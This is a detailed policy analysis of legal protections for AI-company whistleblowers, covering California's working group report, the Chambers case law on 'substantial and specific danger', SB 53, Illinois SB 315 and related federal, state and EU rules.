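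This may be correct as a general statement about whistleblower law, but it describes California law poorly. The group never mentioned section 1102.5, which an engineer at an AI company can use without a government contract. Someone who knew only section 3.3 might conclude that California's AI employees had almost no protection, and would not learn where the real gaps were.

### What the section relies on

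The working group had promised evidence-based advice, but there was little evidence on whistleblowing at AI companies. The most relevant source was Henry Wu's *AI Whistleblowing* (2025), which the group quoted on whistleblowers' role in exposing misconduct and identifying systemic risks. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, written the following year, describes Wu's paper as the only other known one devoted to designing whistleblower policy for AI, and as more theoretical. It adds that only a few empirical studies of whistleblowing in general exist.

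The group took its finding that existing laws focus on violations from Michelle Nie's *Governments Need to Protect AI Industry Whistleblowers*, published in AI Policy Bulletin in February 2025, less than a month before the group released its draft. The article compares protections in several jurisdictions, including the EU and the United States at the federal level. The group used L. Paige Whitaker's 2007 overview of the Whistleblower Protection Act for its list of design questions.

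The idea of good-faith reporting came from *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) by Shayne Longpre and colleagues. That paper is about outside researchers, whom a company can ban from its platform or sue. Employees are only partly comparable to outside researchers because they also have to consider their salary, equity and confidentiality agreement.

These sources are adequate for describing what whistleblower laws contain. But Bommasani and colleagues took no claims from them about whether such laws lead more people to speak up, or whether the warnings turn out to be accurate. The group's case for protection is therefore a reasoned argument supported by little data.

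### How strong is the advice?

The group sounded most enthusiastic in the executive summary. In the sixth of its eight principles, it called whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and the public sharing of information "key instruments to increase transparency", and it added that clear protections could bring out information that developers don't disclose themselves.

The body of the report is more cautious. In section 3.3, Bommasani and colleagues wrote that policymakers "may consider" covering lawful but risky conduct, and they took no position on contractors. They also wrote that the report did not argue for or against any particular legislation, and that officials "could consider" its principles when drafting new laws. The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models (2024) had similarly announced the project as a report for the "consideration" of the Governor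 and Legislature.

The group wrote more firmly on other subjects. In its chapter on thresholds, which determine the companies and models that a rule covers, it recommended matching each threshold to the purpose of the rule. It also advised against using ordinary measures of company size, such as the number of employees, and against relying on training compute alone. It could have written as firmly about contractors or dangerous but lawful conduct.

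Many readers took the report to be saying something stronger. Bloomberg Law's *California AI Panel Calls for More Disclosure From Developers* (2025) described the group as "urging lawmakers" to grant whistleblower protections to developers' employees. Advocates had read the draft similarly three months earlier. The Transparency Coalition's *California posts surprisingly promising AI Working Group draft report* said the draft recommended legislation to protect whistleblowers. Encode (2025), a youth-led advocacy organisation, said the draft's recommendations on auditing and whistleblowers included "key provisions" of SB 1047, the bill Newsom had vetoed.

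These accounts are right that the working group supported whistleblower protections, which its report calls a key instrument. They go too far if they suggest that the group asked for a specific law. The report is consistent with either a broad bill covering contractors and all serious risks or a narrow one covering only employees who report violations.

### Enforcement and non-disclosure agreements

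In a footnote, Bommasani and colleagues wrote that they had deliberately avoided discussing how the state would enforce whistleblower protections and how the protections would interact with contracts such as non-disclosure agreements. They called both "essential considerations in designing whistleblower policy" and cited a 1998 law review article by Jodi Short on the use of non-disclosure agreements to silence whistleblowers.

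The working group cited the right-to-warn letter, but its footnote leaves out the main complaint behind the letter, since a ban on dismissal would have done nothing for people who had already resigned and signed OpenAI's exit papers.

A law based on section 3.3 would need its own rule on contracts. If it only protected employees from dismissal for reporting serious but lawful dangers, a tester who reported one might keep her job and still face a claim that she had broken her confidentiality agreement. The ban on gagging policies in section 1102.5 would not help her, because it covers only disclosures of violations.

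Leaving out enforcement has a similar effect. An employee's decision to speak may depend more on what she can recover and how much she has to prove than on any definition of a qualifying risk. The group was open about the omission, and a full treatment of either subject would have needed far more space than all of section 3.3. Still, the section could easily have fitted a sentence advising legislators to ensure that private contracts could not cancel the new protections.

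### From the draft to the final version

The group invited comments on its draft until 8 April 2025 and received more than 60 submissions. Academia, business and civil society each contributed at least a quarter of them. Bommasani and colleagues summarised the comments without naming anyone, and reported that some commenters wanted a fuller discussion of whistleblower protections, including how new protections would relate to existing ones.

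The list of revisions at the end of the final version mentions whistleblowers once, saying that the group added references to protections for people who are not employees. The revision made the question of whether to protect them more visible to legislators. In section 3.3, in the passage on contractors and third parties, the group described a benefit and a drawback but left the choice open.

Bullock and Arnold had sent in three suggestions on the last day for comments, each with proposed wording. They first asked the group to clarify that a warning need not involve a breach of company policy to be protected. They feared that the draft's phrase about violating company policies might lead lawmakers to require such a breach, which would give companies a reason to avoid strict policies. They proposed deleting or qualifying the phrase, and adding the federal standard of a substantial and specific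 danger to public health or safety.

The final version keeps the phrase and does not include the federal standard. In context, the breach of company policy reads more naturally as an example of risky conduct than as a requirement, and the group immediately went on to mention "a broader range of activities". Bullock and Arnold were probably guarding against a misreading rather than correcting the group's view. But they showed that a careful reader could misread the passage, and the group could have clarified it with a few words.

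They next suggested describing section 1102.5 and supplied a sentence to do so. The final version does not include that sentence, even though the working group acknowledged comments about existing protections.

Lastly, Bullock and Arnold asked for a more specific recommendation on what should happen after an employee makes a report. The draft already mentioned ensuring clarity about how whistleblowers can report safely. They wanted the group to also suggest a secure government hotline or office for AI disclosures, with procedures for receiving information, sharing it with the right officials and acting on it. They argued that this would reduce companies' risk of leaked trade secrets and give whistleblowers more reason to think the personal risk worthwhile. Without it, they expected that no official would be clearly responsible for the information and that the state might waste it.

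They also thought that uncertainty about future AI systems was a reason to build this capacity early, so that people would be in place to respond quickly to whatever insiders report. California had the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline, but its staff may have no agency to refer a caller to if the danger breaks no law. The final version repeats the draft's words about clarity and does not propose a hotline. The closest it comes is mentioning "a designated entity in the government" as one possible recipient of reports.

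The group adopted none of the three suggestions and did not explain these decisions individually. Bommasani and colleagues said only that they held different views on many of the critical comments they received, and that those comments deserved continued public discussion.

### Did the report say too little?

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) was pleased that the group had identified whistleblower protection as a gap and looked beyond violations of law, but thought the recommendations fell well short of what the EU already requires. Its main objections were to the treatment of contractors and the lack of any discussion of public disclosure. The EU directive protects people who go public when other channels have failed, and AIWI argued that California needed something similar for employees who suspect imminent harm. The letter's signatories had asked companies for much the same, so the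 group had a reason to discuss the idea even if it meant to reject it.

AIWI also wanted the company to carry the whole burden of proof, as it said employers in the EU do. It argued that California's first step, the contributing-factor test, is hard for an employee to meet without access to managers' messages. It also criticised the state's $10,000 civil penalty, since staff at frontier companies often earn several hundred thousand dollars a year or more.

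Other complaints concerned what happens inside companies and agencies. The EU directive sets time limits of seven days for acknowledging a report and three months for giving feedback. AIWI warned that people who hear nothing back may feel powerless and go public when they otherwise would not have. It also asked for companies to prove that their training works, for example by showing that 90% of a random sample of employees can correctly answer 80% of non-trivial questions about their whistleblowing rights. It wanted the offices that receive reports to have technical staff or the means to consult independent experts quickly.

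AIWI based some of this on its own survey of people at frontier AI companies. One respondent in the United States felt poorly informed about the company's procedures and uncomfortable asking about them. Another would not have approached a regulator without knowing whom to contact. These answers are plausible, but the survey was still open at the time. AIWI published rephrased comments and a general statement that very few insiders trusted the government to act quickly and knowledgeably, but it did not say how many people had replied.

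Several of these criticisms treat deliberate omissions as oversights. The burden of proof and the size of penalties are matters of enforcement, which the group expressly excluded in the footnote. The exclusion may have been unwise, as AIWI would presumably argue, but the group did not endorse California's existing rules by making it.

There is also a reasonable case for keeping the section short. The group had to cover testing, incident reporting and thresholds as well as whistleblowers. Newsom had asked for a solution informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities" in his veto message on SB 1047, which a California Assembly committee quoted in its analysis of SB 53. Little research on AI whistleblowing existed, so the group could hardly have given an empirical reason for choosing a three-month deadline over a six-month one. Some commenters wanted it to concentrate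 on specific implementation, but a precise recommendation would have rested on analogy with other industries.

Legislators were also already working on the details. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the 27 March 2025 version of SB 53 would have protected people who reported "critical risks" and required developers to provide a process for anonymous reports. The committee had scheduled its hearing for 8 April, the day comments on the group's draft closed. Detailed advice from the group would have looked like a list of amendments to a pending bill, and the group had promised not to take sides on legislation.

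The working group could probably have backed protection for warnings about serious but lawful dangers without starting another fight like the one over SB 1047. The Institute for Law & AI observed in *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* that AI whistleblower laws had proved less controversial than one might expect, even among industry figures who usually oppose regulation. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) later provided the sort of specific advice AIWI had found missing. It recommends that legislators protect disclosures of dangers to public health and safety, as New York does, and treats SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk as a lower bar.

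Lack of space is a weaker excuse for leaving out section 1102.5, because any California proposal would have to build on that law, and Bullock and Arnold had already written a sentence about it.

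## How can a law protect warnings about conduct that breaks no law?

The working group suggested that California consider protecting warnings about more than lawbreaking, but left the wording to legislators. In their comments on the group's draft, Bullock and Arnold quoted federal and state laws that legislators could use as models, since they already protected employees who reported dangers that broke no law. These laws differ in the threshold they set for the danger and in whether the employee needs objective grounds for her belief or only has to hold it honestly.

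The choice of test can decide a case like this one. An engineer at an AI company tests a new model three weeks before its release. She finds that it can spot and correct a user's mistakes in trying to produce a dangerous virus, help that would otherwise have to come from an experienced virologist. The company has no written policy on biological risks, and no law forbids the release. Her managers thank her but keep the release date. She takes the results to the state attorney general, and the company fires her.

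### The available tests

Many whistleblower laws, including California's section 1102.5, protect employees only when they report a violation of law. Section 1102.5 would not protect the engineer, because she has no law to point to. A legislature could instead protect reports that a company broke its own written policy, but that would not help her either, because her company never wrote one.

Other laws protect warnings based on the danger itself. The best-known wording is "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", from the federal law for government employees, the Whistleblower Protection Act. PEER's *Whistleblower Protection Act*, an extract of the statute from a group that represents public employees, lists this danger alongside violations of law, gross mismanagement, gross waste of funds and abuse of authority. Any one of these is enough, so an employee who reports a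 danger does not also have to show that anyone broke a rule.

Illinois applies nearly the same words to private companies. The Illinois General Assembly's *Retaliation for certain disclosures prohibited*, a section of the state's general Whistleblower Act, protects an employee who believes in good faith that an activity, policy or practice of her employer breaks state or federal law, or poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. She can take the information to a government or law enforcement agency, to a supervisor, principal officer or board member, or to a public body in an investigation or hearing. The employer may not punish her for making the disclosure or threatening to make it.

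New York's general whistleblower law, section 740 of its Labor Law, also covers dangers to public health and safety. According to the Institute for Law & AI, such state laws, including New York's, cover significant harm to even one person, so the engineer would not have to show that the virus could kill many people.

Federal law sets a lower threshold for railroad workers. Bullock and Arnold quote the statute as protecting a worker who reports "in good faith, a hazardous safety or security condition". The words "substantial" and "specific" do not appear, so the worker does not have to estimate how likely an accident is or how bad it would be. If a legislature copied this test for AI, the engineer would meet it easily. But an inspector can usually see a railway hazard, such as a cracked rail. AI developers have fewer agreed signs of a hazard, and almost any worrying behaviour by a model might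 qualify.

### The trouble with a company-policy test

A test based on whether a company broke its own policy has some appeal. The company wrote the policy, so it can hardly call the standard unfair, and an employee can compare the policy with what her managers did without having to prove that anyone was in danger. The working group's example of risky but lawful conduct was a release that ignored the company's safety policy.

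Bullock and Arnold objected that such a test would change which policies companies write. Suppose two developers are about to release models with the same dangerous biological abilities. One has promised in writing not to release such a model until its safeguards work, and the other has promised nothing. If both go ahead without safeguards, the law would protect an employee who reports the first company but not one who reports the second. The promise therefore creates a legal risk for the first company, and its lawyers would have reason to advise deleting it or replacing it with a promise of "appropriate safeguards," which no company could clearly break.

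The employees would then lose their protection, and the public would lose the safety policy. Bullock and Arnold called the limitation "highly unusual" and thought it might lead companies to act more riskily overall. They gave no evidence that companies draft safety policies with whistleblower law in mind, and pressure from customers or governments may push developers to publish strict policies anyway. But large companies have lawyers review what they publish, and those lawyers would easily see the incentive.

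The problem is smaller where the law requires a policy. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it, so an employee who reports a breach of the framework is reporting a breach of law. A large developer must therefore have a policy, though it can write a vague one. Legislators can avoid most of the difficulty by letting employees use a breach of company policy as evidence of danger without making it a condition of protection. The engineer's protection would then not depend on whether her company had written a policy.

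### How courts read "substantial and specific"

Courts explained the phrase most fully in a dispute over police staffing. Teresa Chambers was chief of the United States Park Police, which patrols federal parks and parkways around Washington. In November 2003, after the White House budget office had decided not to seek more money for the force, she told a Washington Post reporter that she had too few officers to keep the public safe. Her superiors put her on leave in December and dismissed her the following July.

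The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals by federal employees, at first treated Chambers's statements as a policy disagreement, which it would protect only if the policy's legitimacy was "not debatable among reasonable people". In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), the Federal Circuit rejected this approach because the board had borrowed a test for gross mismanagement. The court held that someone who disagrees with a policy may also be disclosing a danger that results from it, and that the board had to consider the danger separately.

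Congress has since put a similar rule into the statute. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, a complaint about a lawful policy decision counts as a disclosure only if the employee reasonably believes it is evidence of one of the listed wrongs or dangers. An AI company could describe nearly any decision to release a model as a judgment about benefits and risks. If the board's first approach had survived, the company could have defeated the engineer's claim by finding a few reasonable experts who supported the release.

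The court named several factors for judging whether a danger is substantial and specific. The likelihood and timing of the harm affect whether the danger is specific. The court would not protect a warning about harm that could happen only under "speculative or improbable conditions", and harm in the near future supports a claim much more than harm in the distant future. Whether the danger is substantial depends on the potential consequences.

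The court illustrated the difference by quoting two examples from a 1978 Senate report. The law protects an engineer at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission who reports that a reactor's cooling system is inadequate, but not an employee of the Environmental Protection Agency who complains that the agency is not doing enough for the environment. The court also cited a board decision, *Sazinski*, which excluded any "negligible, remote, or ill-defined peril" that involves no particular person, place or thing. In an earlier case, *Herman*, the court had refused to protect the disclosure of a merely possible future danger.

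The board ruled against Chambers again, and the case returned to the Federal Circuit. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), the court focused on her statement that traffic accidents had increased on the Baltimore-Washington Parkway, where two officers often patrolled instead of the recommended four. It held that the law protected this statement because she had identified a serious harm and its cause, and the harm had already happened. The court found her belief reasonable partly because she had expertise in public safety and her supervisor had acknowledged that staffing could affect road safety.

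The court did not protect everything she told the reporter. She had also said she had asked for $8 million more for the next year. Her lawyers argued that this figure was part of the same warning, because the lack of money caused the shortage of officers. The court disagreed, since the figure did not disclose any danger. An employee can therefore be protected for some statements in an interview but not others.

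In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2011), the Merit Systems Protection Board ordered the department to cancel Chambers's dismissal, six and a half years after it had taken effect.

### The engineer's case under a danger test

These rulings interpret a statute for federal employees, and they do not bind a state judge interpreting the same words in a state law. But a judge with few local precedents would probably consult them, so they are a reasonable guide to how the engineer's case might turn out.

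The consequences are her strongest point, since a dangerous virus could kill a great many people. Likelihood is harder to show, because someone would have to want to make the virus, obtain laboratory materials, get past whatever safeguards the released model had, and succeed. The company would call this chain of events speculative, point out that an attack might come years later or never, and cite *Herman*.

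The example of the nuclear engineer gives the AI engineer a good answer. A reactor with a weak cooling system may run for years without an accident, and an accident may also require some other failure. Congress still meant to protect the nuclear engineer's warning, because the warning was about a fault in a particular system that could lead to a particular kind of disaster. The AI engineer has found this kind of fault in a model that her company is about to release.

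How she writes her report would matter too. If she gives the test results, explains why the safeguards don't block the answers and names the release date, her case resembles the nuclear engineer's. If she writes only that the company does not take biological risks seriously, her case is more like that of the Environmental Protection Agency employee, even if she is right and has the same results but leaves them out. A court should probably protect the detailed report, though the case law would allow it to rule the other way.

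The test works less well for earlier warnings. A researcher may see from a series of experiments that the company's next model, not yet trained, will probably be able to give the same help. Regulators could do most with her information at that stage because they would have time to prepare. But the harm is also further off and less certain, which counts against her on two of the court's factors.

The Illinois General Assembly's *HB2925* (2025), a bill to amend the state's Whistleblower Act, would have covered reports about a "past, current, or future activity", wording that the current section of the act does not contain. This would help an employee who reports a release her company is only planning. But the wording applies to the employer's activity and not to the harm, so she would still need to show that she believed the resulting danger was substantial and specific.

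### Good faith or reasonable belief?

Legislators can set the requirement for an employee's state of mind separately from the requirement for the size of the danger. The federal act requires a reasonable belief about a substantial and specific danger, while Illinois requires a good-faith belief about nearly the same thing.

Until January 2025, the Illinois General Assembly's section required reasonable cause to believe that the information disclosed a violation of law. The current version requires good faith instead and adds dangers to the list of subjects. A legislature may have good reason to make both changes together, because an employee who reports a danger may have only her judgment to rely on, whereas she could check a suspected violation against a statute.

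The difference would matter if the engineer had made a mistake. If she followed the company's normal testing method and an unknown flaw in the software produced the alarming result, her belief was reasonable, and either wording would protect her. If she ignored a warning that the test had failed, her belief was honest but probably not reasonable, so she would be protected in Illinois but not under the federal wording.

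A good-faith test is easier for an employee to rely on in advance, because she knows whether she is sincere but can only guess how a judge will later view her evidence. This matters a good deal at an AI company, where competent researchers may interpret the same results differently. A reasonableness test is also harder on employees outside the safety team. The court gave weight to Chambers's expertise, and an office manager who came across the same test results would have no such expertise.

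However, a good-faith test can turn a case into an argument about the employee's motives. If the engineer had just received a poor performance review, her employer could claim that she reported the model to protect herself and never believed it was dangerous. Under a reasonableness test, the argument would mainly be about what she knew and whether it supported her warning. An employee with strong evidence and a known grudge against her manager may do better under the reasonableness test, even though it sounds stricter.

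Legislators can also apply one test to reports made inside the company and the other to reports made outside it. A mistaken report to the company's own safety office does little harm and may prompt someone to find the mistake, while a mistaken report to a government agency uses public resources and can harm the company's reputation. It therefore makes sense to require less of employees who report internally.

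This arrangement fails if the law encourages internal reports made in good faith but forbids retaliation only against people with reasonable cause. The Institute for Law & AI found this mismatch in SB 53. An employee can use the anonymous internal channel properly, have her identity leak, and have no claim under the statute because her evidence was too weak. The simplest correction is to forbid retaliation against anyone who uses the channel in good faith.

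### Objections and how drafters can answer them

Business groups told California's legislators that protection should stay tied to illegal acts because everyone can look up a statute. The Chambers case gives this objection some support. After the court explained the standard in 2008, the board's two members applied it to the same newspaper article, and one found several protected statements while the other found none. If specialists in whistleblower law can disagree this much, an engineer cannot be sure whether the law protects her warning.

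Drafters can reduce the uncertainty by writing the factors into the statute, so that employees do not have to find them in a court opinion. They can also list typical cases, such as a model that gives expert help with a biological weapon, and state that other dangers count too.

A law can also set a numerical threshold for the harm. SB 53 protects warnings about a danger only if the danger results from a catastrophic risk, which must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The Institute for Law & AI thinks this could frighten employees into silence, because nobody can calculate the harm from a new kind of model with any confidence. The institute pointed out that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify under SB 53 as written. The danger must also come from a single incident, so a model that threatened hundreds of people separately, at different times, might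 not qualify either. The threshold is easier for a judge to apply after people have died than for an employee who is trying to prevent the deaths and has to guess how many there would be.

Companies may also worry about mistaken reports, and about employees who report a danger only to make themselves harder to dismiss. The belief tests exclude some of these reports, since an employee who invents a danger fails both. For the rest, legislators can rely on a defence that the federal act and California law both give employers, which is to prove that they would have taken the same action anyway. A company could still dismiss the engineer for missing work if it had documents proving that it had already decided to do so.

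Chambers's dismissal shows how this defence can fail when the employer has a weaker case. The board and the court agreed that she had failed to follow some instructions and had gone outside the chain of command. But those incidents happened between March and September 2003, and the agency took no disciplinary action over them until after she spoke to the press. The board concluded that the agency would have taken no action against her without the disclosures, so the dismissal did not stand despite her misconduct.

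Legislators could also limit protection to employees whose work concerns safety. The Institute for Law & AI acknowledged that this should produce better-informed reports. But the limit would exclude the engineer if she worked on making the model faster and found the biological problem by accident.

There is little evidence on whether wider protection leads to many bad reports. The AI Whistleblower Initiative stated that the EU's broad rules had not produced an overwhelming number of reports, and that companies were very satisfied with their expanded internal channels. It cited a 2021 study by EQS, which sells whistleblowing software and so has an interest in the result. European law also mostly covers reports of lawbreaking, so the experience may not apply to reports of lawful dangers.

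The objection about leaks is the most serious in the engineer's case. A competitor could learn from her test results how the company evaluates its models, or a terrorist could learn which questions to ask. The usual answer is to restrict who may receive the information. Illinois law protects disclosures to government agencies and to people in charge at the company, but not to newspapers.

Federal employees have more freedom, and Chambers could rely on a conversation with a reporter. But according to *Whistleblower Protection Laws*, a notice from the U.S. Trade and Development Agency, their protection does not cover disclosures that the law specifically prohibits and that an executive order requires to be kept secret for national defence or foreign affairs. A state could similarly let employees describe a danger publicly but require them to share hazardous technical details only with an agency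 that has secure systems. A blanket exception for trade secrets would go too far, since a company could label unpublished test results as trade secrets and so exclude the evidence an employee most needs to give.

Legislators can further protect secrets by limiting how much of a report the law covers. The court protected Chambers's statements about accidents but not those about the budget. By the same reasoning, the engineer could safely give the attorney general the test results, but might not be protected if she added an unrelated document on how the company trains its models.

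The agency that receives a report must also keep its contents secret. The Illinois General Assembly's new AI law, *Public Act 104-0538*, exempts several kinds of document from public records requests, including "any covered employee report made under Section 30". But the act's provisions on employee reports are in section 20, and section 30 is a general clause about duties under other laws. A court would probably correct such an obvious mistake, but an employee or a company deciding whether to trust the state with dangerous information would prefer not to rely on that.

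### What AI legislation has chosen

Illinois has the newest of the state laws. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law firm counts it as the third comprehensive state law on frontier AI, after California's and New York's.

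SB 315, like SB 53, combines a danger test with a catastrophe threshold. It protects a covered employee who has reasonable cause to believe that a frontier developer has violated the act or that its work creates a "specific and substantial danger" to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general, the state's emergency management agency, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company.

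The engineer might meet this test. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which replaced the bill's whole text in May, listed expert-level assistance with a biological weapon as one source of catastrophic risk. She would need grounds to think the model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law excludes information that is already publicly accessible in a similar form, and the company could reply that this exclusion applied. It could also deny that she was a covered employee if biological testing was not part of her job.

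Illinois's older Whistleblower Act is broader than SB 315, the state's new AI law. It covers every employee, sets no minimum number of victims and requires only good faith. SB 315 expressly leaves that act in force, including for employees outside the covered group who report violations of SB 315. An engineer in Illinois who wanted to warn about dangerous but lawful conduct would therefore usually do better to rely on the older act.

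SB 315's other provisions are more useful than its test. It forbids developers to sign contracts that stop covered employees from making disclosures that either law protects, which would rule out the worst uses of a confidentiality agreement. Covered employees may use the attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline, and developers must notify them of their rights. Large developers must also run an internal process for anonymous disclosures, send the employee monthly updates, and share the disclosures with officers and directors every quarter. An officer or director whom the employee accuses does not receive that disclosure. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents the internal process as an improvement on California's law, but SB 53 already requires a similar one.

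Enforcement may be a weakness. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but the act's list of punishable violations does not include retaliation. The act also creates no private right to sue over violations. A dismissed employee would probably have to sue under the general Whistleblower Act, which makes that act's broad wording even more important.

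New York's RAISE Act, which places duties on frontier developers, was due to take effect on 1 January 2027, Mondaq reported in April 2026. The act has no whistleblower protections, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. This omission matters less than it would in California, because New York's general law already covers contractors and warnings about public danger. The engineer could use that law without anyone having to decide whether her work made her a covered employee, but she would not have the internal process or the AI-specific contract ban that Illinois provides.

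Congress has considered a national rule but has not passed one. Senator Grassley introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on 15 May 2025 with Republican and Democratic co-sponsors, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. In July 2026, PolicySoup's bill tracker, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, listed the bill as still in committee, with no hearings or amendments.

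The bill would protect people who report "AI security vulnerabilities or AI violations". The U.S. Senate text's definition of a vulnerability begins with "any failure or lapse", so an employee who reports one would not have to find a broken law. Summaries differ on what else the bill covers. Congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* refers to security problems and legal violations, while LegisLetter's *S. 1792* mentions "a safety failure nobody else can see". LegisLetter's description fits the engineer's discovery much better.

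The bill's remedies are stronger than those in most state laws. An employee could complain to the Department of Labor and go to federal court if the department did not act. If she won, she could get her job back with double back pay. No contract could waive these rights, including an exit agreement like OpenAI's. LegisLetter lists Congress, the Justice Department and her own boss among those she could warn.

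The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups, including the National Whistleblower Center and Encode AI, wrote to the chairman of the labour committee in support of the bill. They argued that insiders had often disclosed conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal". They described these disclosures only in general terms, such as engineers exposing powerful models that companies had released without proper safeguards. Their letter is therefore better evidence of what advocates wanted than of how often such cases occur.

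Colorado's HB25-1212 stated the principle most directly. As Bullock and Arnold quoted it in April 2025, the bill would have protected an employee with reasonable cause to believe that a developer's activities posed "a substantial risk to public safety or security", even if the developer was complying with every law. The wording sets no casualty threshold and does not require a specific risk, so it would have covered the engineer and perhaps the researcher with an early warning. But it was only a proposal, and Colorado was not among the three states that Morrison Foerster counted as having comprehensive frontier AI laws in July 2026.

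Bullock and Arnold described an earlier Illinois bill, HB 3506, as similar to the first version of SB 53 in protecting disclosures about "critical risks". An Illinois General Assembly amendment to the bill defined an adverse employment action as one that a reasonable employee would find materially adverse. This would have covered subtler punishments than dismissal, such as moving the engineer to a job with no access to test results. Illinois later enacted a different bill, SB 315, as its frontier AI law.

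Article 87 of the European Union's AI Act applies the Whistleblowing Directive to reports of infringements of the act. The act has no danger test for whistleblowers, so the engineer would have to connect the biological danger to one of the duties it places on developers of general-purpose models, such as a duty to assess and reduce serious risks. If she could, the directive would protect her even as a contractor, and its rules on public disclosure might protect her if the authorities did nothing. If the company had met all its duties under the act and the model was still dangerous, she would be in much the same position as under section 1102.5.

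## How did whistleblower protection get into SB 53?

Senator Wiener put whistleblower protections into SB 53 on 27 February 2025, 19 days before the working group released its draft report, so the report did not produce them. He had also included them in SB 1047 the year before. Legislators nonetheless presented SB 53 as the working group's advice turned into law. In *SB 53* (2025), its analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the bill "seeks to implement the report's recommendations".

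### The section in SB 1047

SB 1047 would have regulated developers of "covered models", which took 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. According to the digest in the California Legislature's *SB 1047*, the bill would have barred developers from stopping employees from giving information to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, or retaliating against them for doing so. The employee needed reasonable cause to believe that the developer was breaking certain requirements of the bill or that a covered model posed "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The ban also covered contractors and subcontractors, so a firm hired to test a model could not have silenced its own staff.

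Protection for reporting an unreasonable risk did not depend on anyone breaking a rule. Both houses of the legislature had therefore voted in 2024 to protect some warnings about lawful dangers, a year before the working group suggested considering such protection.

The National Law Review wrote that the section took notable steps towards addressing the concerns of the right-to-warn letter's signatories. The section let employees report to only two recipients, both state officials, which was fewer than the signatories wanted. The resemblance doesn't show that Wiener wrote the section in response to the letter.

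When Newsom vetoed the bill, he objected to regulating models by their size and cost, and to applying strict standards to even basic uses of a large system. He did not criticise the whistleblower section in the long extract from his veto message that the Assembly committee reprinted, so Wiener had some reason to think that this section could survive in a new bill.

### SB 53 before the report

Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025 as a placeholder that said only that the legislature intended to pass safeguards for frontier models, which might include the working group's findings. On 27 February he replaced that statement with two proposals, one for whistleblower protections and one for CalCompute, a public computing cluster. In the California Legislature's text of that date, the mention of the working group is struck out. Wiener had evidently expected to use the group's findings, but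 he wrote the whistleblower provision without waiting for them.

The whistleblower section in the February text of SB 53 was probably adapted from SB 1047. The bill defined "critical risk" and "foundation model", but one clause referred to people who deal with "critical harm from covered models and covered model derivatives". "Critical harm" and "covered model" are terms from SB 1047 that SB 53 did not define, so whoever adapted the old section most likely missed the phrase. The new bill also applied to developers that had spent at least $100 million on computing power to train a model, close to the cost threshold in SB 1047.

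By February, the bill already contained much of the final law. It let employees report to the Attorney General, federal authorities or a colleague with authority to deal with the problem if they had reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities posed a critical risk, or that it had made false or misleading statements about how it managed such risks. It also required developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting process, send monthly updates to anyone who used it, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter.

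Wiener amended the bill again on 27 March, nine days after the working group released its draft. The amendments changed some details of the group that would plan CalCompute, such as whether its members would be paid, but left the whistleblower chapter as it was. Any new ideas about whistleblowers that Wiener took from the draft were therefore not in his first amendments after its release.

The bill's supporters did not need the report to make their case either. In *SB 53* (2025), its analysis for a hearing on 8 April, the Senate Judiciary Committee argued for the whistleblower provision without citing the working group. It quoted a letter from the bill's three sponsors (the advocacy groups Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action) and their allies. They made much the same argument about broad non-disclosure agreements and dangers that break no law as the signatories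 of the right-to-warn letter had made ten months earlier.

The sponsors also wrote that requiring an anonymous internal process would turn an emerging industry norm into law, because OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft already had internal processes for raising concerns.

The committee received no opposition in time for the hearing and approved the bill 13–0. On 28 May the full Senate passed it 37–0, according to LegiScan's bill history, *CA SB53* (2025). The working group published its final report almost three weeks later.

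### What the report changed

The report had a much clearer effect on the rest of SB 53. In April the bill dealt only with whistleblowers and CalCompute. By 8 July, three weeks after the final report, it also required large developers to publish their safety protocols and a transparency report with each new model, and to tell the state about critical safety incidents. In a statement printed in *SB 53* (2025), the earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, dated 16 July, Wiener said these duties drew on the working group's recommendations. The committee then proposed further amendments, including yearly outside audits from 2030, and credited several of them to the report.

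The timing and the legislators' statements support this account, but the report was not the only influence. SB 1047 had also required safety protocols and audits, and the committee later named that bill, the EU's AI Act and the report as inspirations.

The new duties also changed the whistleblower clause. An employee could now report that a developer had violated the bill's transparency rules, which included a ban on false statements about catastrophic risk. This replaced the February provision on false or misleading statements. However, section 1102.5 already protects employees who report violations of state law, so the new duties alone would have given most of them nearly the same protection. The report's influence is therefore easiest to trace in the part of the clause that California employees needed least. The part covering dangers that break no law came from Wiener's earlier drafts.

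The report may also be the source of a smaller addition in the committee's July amendments, which required the Attorney General to publish an anonymized summary of whistleblower reports each year. The Senate Rules Committee's analysis for the final Senate vote, *SB 53* (2025), listed these summaries among the safeguards that the bill took from the working group.

The report also gave the clause political support. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly committee, told the September hearing that the whistleblower protections had been in the bill "since the beginning" and that the working group's report had "backed up" the idea, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). The drafts support her account that the protections came before the report's endorsement.

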